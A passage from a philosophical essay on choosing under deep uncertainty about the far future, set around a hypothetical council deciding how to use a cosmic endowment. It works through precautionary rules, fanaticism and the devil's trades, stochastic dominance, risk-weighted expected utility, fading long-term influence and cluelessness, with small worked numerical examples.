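Here μ(s) is the degree of membership of a listed state s, and w(e, s) and w(f, s) are the values of the two options in that state. The sum on the right is the total advantage of e in the listed states. On the left, μ(r) is the degree of membership of the residual state, and δₗ is the least by which f would do better than e in that state. If δᵤ is the most by which f would do better, then e is at least as good as f when the sum is μ(r)δᵤ or more. When the sum lies between these limits, the two options have no definite ranking.

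The paper gives no numbers for this condition, but the council's case can provide some. Let e be a permanent plan for the whole endowment and f a smaller settlement that later generations could undo.

| State | Degree of membership | Value of e | Value of f | Weighted advantage of e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory right | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Theory wrong | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Total | | | | 0.2 |

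Suppose that in the residual state the settlement would do better than the permanent plan by 0.5 to 1.5. The settlement wins if μ(r) × 0.5 is at least 0.2, which requires μ(r) to be at least 0.4. The permanent plan wins if μ(r) is about 0.13 or less.

Dominitz and Manski also apply their method to minimax regret, weighting each regret by degree of membership. The largest weighted regret for the settlement in the listed states is 0.3, so the settlement wins if μ(r) × 1.5 is at least 0.3, which means μ(r) must be at least 0.2. They found that the same extension of maximin often violates conditions they consider reasonable. For example, if every outcome is positive, a state with a membership of 0 has a weighted value of 0 and becomes the worst case, even though a membership of 0 is supposed to mean that the state is impossible.

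The condition shows that someone can favour the safer option without contradiction, by weighing the surprises rather than forbidding the risk. The council must still judge μ(r), which Dominitz and Manski admit people may find hard. Manson's objection also applies in a new form, because if a surprise might favour the permanent plan, δₗ is negative and no value of μ(r) satisfies the condition. Minimax regret could still select the settlement if the worst surprise for the plan was bad enough. The council would need some reason to think that surprises are mostly bad for permanent plans. One reason is that people who keep their options open can respond to a surprise, although a reversible settlement would also leave them exposed to new dangers for longer.

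### Which principles the theorems reach

The theorems apply most directly to rules that compare acts by their chance of catastrophe. A council that follows Jonas or Taleb in refusing to accept any genuine risk of ruin for ordinary benefits can be consistent, but only if it makes no exceptions. A council that sets a 1% limit can also be consistent if it applies the limit to all its decisions together.

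Maximin ignores likelihoods, so it does not imply Peterson's precaution condition. The rule that squares the probability of each improvement also avoids the contradiction. It gives every act a single score, so its rankings are transitive, and a large enough benefit can make up for extra risk. It violates the precaution condition, but a cautious council could drop that condition and still give bad outcomes extra weight.

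Requirements for review, delay or outside agreement don't rank acts. Peterson argues against the precautionary principle as a decision rule, and according to Boyer-Kassem he allows that it might still guide what people believe or how they go about choosing. A rule that forbids permanent steps until independent reviewers approve them doesn't rank a reviewed plan above an unreviewed one, so Peterson's conditions don't apply to it.

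The council still needs a reason to adopt such a rule. If its reason is that review reduces the chance of catastrophe and nothing else matters as much, it is relying on a ranking of the kind the theorems cover. If it would end the review after 95 years because of the risk of extinction, it has already accepted a trade-off.

Procedures can also create contradictions, as Condorcet discovered. Suppose three groups of reviewers rank three plans. The first group prefers X to Y to Z, the second Y to Z to X, and the third Z to X to Y. Two groups then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the majority's ranking is circular even though each group's ranking is consistent. The council could avoid the circle by submitting one plan at a time for approval or rejection. But if all three plans were good enough to pass, the first one submitted would determine how the endowment is used.

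## Whether expected value can be trusted when the stakes are astronomical

Expected value avoids Peterson's contradictions because it lets a large enough benefit make up for any extra risk. This also lets an outcome with a probability of one in 10^20 decide what the council should do, if enough lives depend on it. Decision theorists call it fanaticism when a tiny probability of enormous value outweighs any certain good. A council that relies on expected value has to accept fanaticism or find a good way to avoid it, and it also needs meaningful probabilities over billions of years.

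### The devil's trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², or about 0.998. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades she holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is less than one in 10^21, and she dies that night.

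Every trade looked excellent, yet the last ticket seems far worse than the first. She could insist that the last ticket is better, which is called fanaticism, or recklessness by Beckstead and Thomas. She could refuse one of the trades however many years the devil added, which they call timidity. Or she could say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means giving up transitivity. These are the only three options, because if a big enough prize can always make up for a slightly lower probability, a chain of such trades leads from certainty to any probability above zero, and transitivity makes the end of the chain better than the start.

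Giving up transitivity has the same drawback here as in Stefánsson's proof, because the devil could charge the woman a fee to get her first ticket back and then start again.

The endowment is finite, which limits the number of trades but does not remove the problem. Suppose the council can settle one star system safely, and each trade multiplies the number of stars by ten but halves the chance of settling any. After twenty trades, the council has about a one-in-a-million chance of settling 10^20 stars. The expected number has risen from 1 to about 10^14, so a council that maximises expected value would take the gamble, even though it almost certainly ends with nobody alive.

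### What it costs to refuse a trade

The most natural way to refuse is to hold that value has an upper limit. Suppose n years of happy life are worth n/(n + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The woman should then stop after the fifth trade, with 100,000 years at a probability of 99.5%. She should refuse the sixth even if the devil offered a trillion years instead of a million. Her 100,000 years are already worth 0.999 out of a maximum of 1, so no extra time could make up for losing another thousandth of her chance.

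A decision rule that puts a limit on value makes the right choice depend on things the chooser cannot affect. In one example, a universe with T units of good lives is worth T/(T + 1), where each unit is 10^33 lives. The council can either create one unit for certain or take an even chance of creating ten units or none.

| Good lives elsewhere in the universe | Value with the certain unit | Value with the gamble | Better choice |
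|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.45 | The certain unit |
| 10 units | 0.92 | 0.93 | The gamble |

To decide, the council would need to know how many people have lived good lives in galaxies it can never reach, because those lives determine how close the universe's total value already is to its limit.

A limit can also make people very cautious even when no probability is small. In another case from Beckstead and Thomas, both options depend on a fair coin. One gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10^10 happy years is already close enough to the limit, the extra second of misery outweighs all the additional happy years.

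A limit does not get rid of long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians believe that the past was wonderful but cannot quite rule out that an earlier generation hid its horrors. If the past was good, the world's value is already near the limit, so a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. The citizens might therefore do better to choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the horrors did happen.

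A limit on value is least attractive when applied to suffering. If badness also had a limit, a council that had already filled many galaxies with misery would have little reason to spare the next one, and it would have reason to risk more suffering for a small chance of less. Most people who accept a limit on the value of good lives would not want one on the badness of bad lives, so tiny probabilities of immense suffering could still dominate their decisions.

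Another approach is to ignore small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. In the simple version, the result depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes, as it did with the earlier cut-offs for maximin. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring the best and worst tails of each option's range of outcomes, except to break ties. But any threshold makes tiny differences in probability decisive. A chance of creating 10^80 lives that falls a trillionth of a percent below the threshold would be no better than a chance of creating one life that lies just above it. A threshold of 0.00001 would also still permit a gamble at 0.000011, which is hardly more sensible than one just below the threshold.

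There is also a general argument against refusing a trade. It starts with a 10% chance that a mechanism will save 1,000 people. Within that 10%, it would clearly be better for the mechanism to save 10,000 people 99 times in a hundred and 999 people the other time. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After a thousand changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people, and otherwise nobody is saved. Anyone who thinks every change was an improvement must prefer this to the original 10% chance of saving 1,000, though switching from one to the other is the sort of trade a timid person refuses.

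### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a choice between two ways to donate $2,000. Buying mosquito nets would certainly save one life, while funding research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, would have perhaps one chance in 10^100 of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Most people would buy the nets. Wilkinson shares this intuition but thinks it deserves little weight, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

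Wilkinson's main argument is that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse results. One way to reject it makes choices depend on scale. Under the n/(n + 100) formula, an even chance of ten years is better than one year for certain, but an even chance of 10,000 years is worse than 1,000 years for certain. That would be reasonable for money, since the tenth car someone buys is less useful than the first. But if value already measures how much each life matters, he sees no reason why multiplying the value of every outcome by the same number should change the ranking.

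A theory can avoid this dependence on scale only by making choices extremely sensitive to probability. At some point, a vast benefit would be no better than an almost worthless one that was very slightly more likely. Nobody can measure probabilities that precisely, so people often couldn't use the theory to decide what to do.

Wilkinson also raises the objection about distant lives, using ancient Egypt in place of other galaxies. People who reject fanaticism may have to study Egyptology before deciding whom to help today. They could adopt a rule under which known past events never matter, but he argues that they would then sometimes fail to rank two options as they already know they would if they learned more about the past.

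These arguments show that fanaticism is harder to reject than it first appears, but not that anyone can live with it. Beckstead and Thomas describe descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and who must divide their resources between building a finite utopia and looking for a way to achieve infinite value. Fanatical descendants who honestly followed their best estimates would waste nearly everything on the search. Each failure would make them surer that it was hopeless, but they would continue until they were completely certain, which might never happen.

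Fanaticism also causes problems in gambles that have no largest prize. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the gamble's expected value is infinite. Every prize is finite, so whatever the player won, she would rather hand it back and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar gamble exists for every fanatical theory, even one that does not use expected value.

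A council that was merely unsure about fanaticism might not escape it. If the council weighs moral theories by expected utility, and always prefers what at least one theory favours and none opposes, its own scale of utility must be a weighted sum of the theories' scales:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Because every weight α is positive, the sum has no upper limit if any one theory's scale has none. Even a 1% credence in such a theory therefore makes the council fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas note that this may be a reason to reject this way of handling moral uncertainty. Someone who follows the theory she finds most credible would avoid the result, but she would ignore every other theory, whatever was at stake.

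### Tarsney's alternative to expected value

Tarsney argues for a weaker rule, that choosing an option is irrational only if another available option stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. This rule permits people to decline extreme gambles but does not require them to.

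This rule seems too permissive when applied only to the value a choice adds. A 1% chance of adding 200 units of value has twice the expected value of adding 1 unit for certain, but neither option dominates, because the gamble is more likely to add 200 units and the safe option is more likely to add at least 1. The rule becomes stricter when people count the total value of the world, most of which they can neither affect nor estimate. No choice then guarantees any particular total, so the safe option loses much of its advantage.

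Suppose the chance that this background value lies more than x units from its central estimate is e^(−x/s), where s measures how uncertain the person is. A gamble with a probability p of adding V units then dominates a certain gain of 1 unit if:

p(1 − e^(−(V − 1)/s)) ≥ (1 − p)(e^(1/s) − 1)

With s at 1,000, the left side is about 0.0018 for the gamble above and the right side about 0.0010, so rationality requires the gamble. But the left side can never exceed p, however large V is, so if p is below about one in a thousand, the gamble never becomes dominant and the person may refuse it. The formula illustrates one kind of background uncertainty, but it fits Tarsney's general results. Enough uncertainty makes any option with a higher expected value dominant, and more uncertainty is needed when the advantage depends on a tiny probability.

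The limit depends on s, so someone a thousand times as uncertain about the rest of the universe would have to accept gambles with a one-in-a-million chance of success. What a person ought to do would again depend on distant things she cannot change, or at least on her uncertainty about them. Tarsney admits that this seems implausible but defends it. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to say that neither option is more rational whenever neither dominates the other, and prefers to use dominance as a backup when expected value fails.

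In the council example, waiting dominates acting if the wait lasts less than about 95 years. Waiting then gives a higher chance of a future worth 1 and, in the harsher version, also a lower chance of a future worth −1, so the council needs no view about tiny probabilities or attitudes to risk. If the wait lasts between 95 and 203 years in the harsher version, expected value still favours waiting, but acting is more likely to bring about the best outcome. Without background uncertainty, the council may then do either. Such uncertainty would settle the choice only if it were large compared with the value of the whole endowment.

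### When cosmic stakes seem to justify atrocity

The belief that everything is at stake can be a mistaken conviction. In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, Häggström imagines the head of the CIA telling the American president that someone in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who the person is or where in Germany to look. A president who took Bostrom's figures literally might conclude that he should kill everyone in Germany with a nuclear strike. Even if he counted only the 10^35 future biological lives, removing a one-in-a-million risk would save 10^29 lives in expectation, far more than the roughly 80 million people in Germany.

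Peter Singer (2021), himself a utilitarian, gives a similar warning in *The Hinge of History*. Almost any present suffering looks small when measured against the whole future. Singer recalls that Lenin and Stalin justified their crimes with the communist future Marx had promised, and the Nazis theirs with a thousand-year Reich. He does not accuse people who worry about existential risk of wanting atrocities, but he points out that Marx did not foresee what others would do in his name.

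A complete calculation would reject the strike. If killing 80 million people had even a 0.1% chance of starting a war that destroyed humanity, the strike would add a thousand times as much risk as it removed. The president should also consider that the intelligence report may be flawed, and he could ask the German police for help. Governments that expected to be bombed on such evidence would hide dangers within their borders and build more weapons. These are good reasons, and they would rule out nearly every real proposal of this kind.

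But a defence that depends on side effects gives the victims little protection. If the president could kill everyone in Germany without any risk of escalation, the same calculation might favour doing it. The calculation is also easy to abuse, since nobody can check a claimed one-in-a-million change in probability, and a leader who wants to attack can always claim one.

Moral constraints offer firmer protection. They forbid killing innocent people as a means to a better future, and expected value applies only to the choices that remain. They are hard to state when the outcome is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses how someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person should judge an act with a minuscule risk of doing so. Banning every such risk would rule out driving to work, but a ban on deliberate killing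 avoids that problem and still forbids the strike.

Many people would allow exceptions to the constraint against killing if the disaster to be prevented were great enough. If they measure the disaster by its expected size, a one-in-a-million threat to 10^35 people will pass almost any threshold, and the constraint will protect nobody. To avoid this, they would have to require that the disaster be likely as well as large, and that killing be the only way to prevent it. A council bound by this rule could not justify killing opponents of its plan on the grounds that delay carried a small risk of extinction. The rule would not help it decide whether to fill the galaxies with minds that might suffer, because that choice need not involve killing anyone.

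### Whether aversion to risk supports precaution

Some people would rather save ten lives for certain than take an even chance of saving nine or eleven. Ordinary expected utility explains this by giving later lives less weight than earlier ones. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks this confuses how much someone values an outcome with how she feels about risk. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, keeps the values fixed and changes the weight of the probabilities instead. The value of an option is:

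Σ [r(P≥x) − r(P>x)] × u(x)

Here u(x) is the utility of outcome x, P≥x is the probability of getting x or something better, and P>x is the probability of getting something strictly better. The function r represents the attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², bad outcomes count for more, and the formula gives the rule described earlier, which starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each improvement by the square of its probability.

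Squaring the probability of the better outcome can favour ending humanity, even though it looks like a respectable foundation for precaution. Suppose the future will be good, worth +1, with probability 0.7 and bad, worth −1, with probability 0.3. Its expected value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Under the squared rule, its value is −1 + 0.49 × 2 = −0.02, which is slightly worse than no future at all, worth 0. Expected value favours survival whenever a good future is more than 50% likely, whereas the squared rule requires about 71%.

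Richard Pettigrew (2022) develops this problem in *Effective Altruism, Risk, and Human Extinction*. Someone who cares about the total value of the long-term future, and is averse enough to risk, may have more reason to hasten extinction than to prevent it, because extinction removes even a small chance of a terrible future. Buchak's own work makes this result harder to dismiss. She has argued that people who choose for others should normally be as cautious as anyone could reasonably want them to be, and nearly everyone affected by the use of the endowment is someone other than the people who decide how to use it.

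A defender of precaution can reply that survival leaves people able to change course. If later generations could recognise half of the bad futures in time and turn them into futures worth 0, the chances would be 70% for +1, 15% for 0 and 15% for −1. The squared rule then gives −1 + 0.85² + 0.7², or about 0.21, which clearly favours survival. Aversion to risk therefore supports protecting humanity only if people remain able to correct their mistakes, or if good futures are much more likely than bad ones. A council that permanently fixed the use of the endowment would prevent people from correcting their mistakes.

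Buchak's theory does not prevent fanaticism either. Squaring a probability of 10^−21 gives 10^−42, but a large enough prize can still make up for that unless utility has an upper limit. In the devil's game, each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its squared probability by only about 0.2%. If utility rises in proportion to the years, even someone who squares the probabilities should accept all 50,000 trades.

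### Whether influence on the far future fades

All these calculations assume that present choices have lasting effects. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) asks whether, as we look further ahead, the importance of the future grows faster than our ability to predict our influence on it declines. Some distant effects are easy to predict. Pointing a laser at the sky, for example, will put photons in a particular region of space a billion years from now. Effects that are both predictable and important are much harder to find. Political and economic forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they extend, and Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts that could be used to measure people's accuracy more than a century ahead.

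In the version of the challenge he studies, people can improve the world for a century or so. A campaign might establish fairer political institutions, for example, but after a million years of wars, revolutions and discoveries, those institutions would be about as likely to exist if the campaign had never happened. He builds two models in which influence fades with time. In one, civilisation spreads through space, so the value at stake grows with the cube of time. In the other, humanity stays on Earth and the value at stake stops growing.

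In a simplified model, if an effect has the same small chance r each year of being wiped out, its expected total value is proportional to 1/r on Earth and to 6/r⁴ in space. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that r is one in a thousand, but thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it is one in a million.

| | Share of expected value from the likely case (r = 1 in 1,000) | Share from the unlikely case (r = 1 in a million) |
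|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth | about 50% | about 50% |
| Humanity spreads through space | about one billionth | nearly all |

The unlikely scenario in which humanity spreads through space accounts for almost all of the expected value. Tarsney concludes that the case for putting the far future first looks robust if people simply maximise expected value and do not mind relying on minuscule probabilities. He also finds that, on some plausible views of the world, the case depends heavily on those probabilities, which raises the question of fanaticism again.

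The challenge is weaker against the council than against most attempts to improve the far future, because the council's plan is supposed to be permanent and extinction is permanent. But if the plan might not last, the council has less reason to wait. Suppose its theory would determine only the first tenth of the future's value, and the rest would be worth half of what it could be, whichever theory the council acted on. In the original version of the example, acting now is then worth 0.09 + 0.45 = 0.54, and acting after study is worth 0.099 + 0.45 = 0.549 if humanity survives. The longest wait worth accepting falls from about 95 years to about 16, because study would improve only a tenth of the future, while extinction would still destroy all of it.

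### When nobody can list the possibilities

A calculation of expected value also needs a list of outcomes. Someone deciding whether to fund a scheme to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight may be unable to list them all. The scheme's importance for the far future depends less on the temperature than on how it changes wars, governments and later technologies, perhaps in ways that nobody has imagined. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the long-term future might have tried to spread Christianity by force. The benefits of science, which now seem far more important, would probably not have occurred to them.

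Some philosophers conclude that the expected value of such a choice is an interval, for example from −0.4 to 0.8. They claim that the evidence doesn't support any single figure, so picking one would be arbitrary. On this view, the interval doesn't contain a true figure that more thought would find. If two options have wide intervals, it may be that neither is better than the other, even after a galaxy of good lives is added to one of them. Such options aren't exactly equal, because if they were, the addition would make one better.

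Two options can sometimes be ranked even when their intervals overlap. If the unknown possibilities affected acting and waiting equally, waiting could be worth 0.1 more whatever those possibilities were. But a delay would change who held power, what they knew and which technologies they had, so the unknowns are unlikely to affect both options equally.

According to a recent argument, keeping options open does not escape the problem, even though it lets people act on new possibilities they discover. Open options are valuable only if people later use them well enough to outweigh any harm from keeping them open. Preserving options also requires choosing a particular policy, which might close them off instead. Early warnings about the danger of AI, for example, may have encouraged people to found the companies that are now racing to build it. Doing more research has the same weakness, because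 nobody knows everything that its results will lead people to do.

The first reply is that unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel out. They would if the council had no evidence about them, but it has evidence on both sides. New technologies have often done harm that nobody foresaw, so the council has reason to expect bad surprises. But people may also notice the dangers of acting more readily than the dangers of doing nothing, which is a reason to think the unnoticed considerations favour action. The council has no reason to expect these two pieces of evidence to balance exactly.

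Greaves and MacAskill reply that people always choose with simplified models, and that it can still be rational to act on the best model available. The council could use something like Dominitz and Manski's residual state to represent everything it has left out, but it would then have to decide how good or bad each option would be in that state. If it has no grounds for choosing a figure, it is still left with the interval.

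Experience may give some grounds for trusting guesses about the long term. Tomasik suggests that a thoughtful person in 1800 who wanted to help the future would have been right to promote peace, wisdom and cooperation, even without foreseeing computers or nuclear weapons. Such aims may be good guesses now for the same reason. Critics reply that two centuries on one planet are a poor guide to billions of years across many galaxies. They are right that the record cannot justify a precise figure, but it does count against the claim that guesses about the long term are worthless. It also favours general aims over a detailed plan that nobody could revise.

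Another reply, from Sylvester Kollin and colleagues (2025), is to set aside the consequences that people cannot assess and compare options by the rest. This would let a donor buy mosquito nets without first working out their effect on the next billion years. The approach is harder to apply to the council's decision, because the answer depends on which consequences the council groups together and sets aside. If it sets aside only the unknown effects of delay, it can again weigh the risk of extinction against the chance of learning more. If it sets aside the whole distant future, extinction counts only as the loss of people alive now and their near descendants, and the endowment no longer affects the decision.
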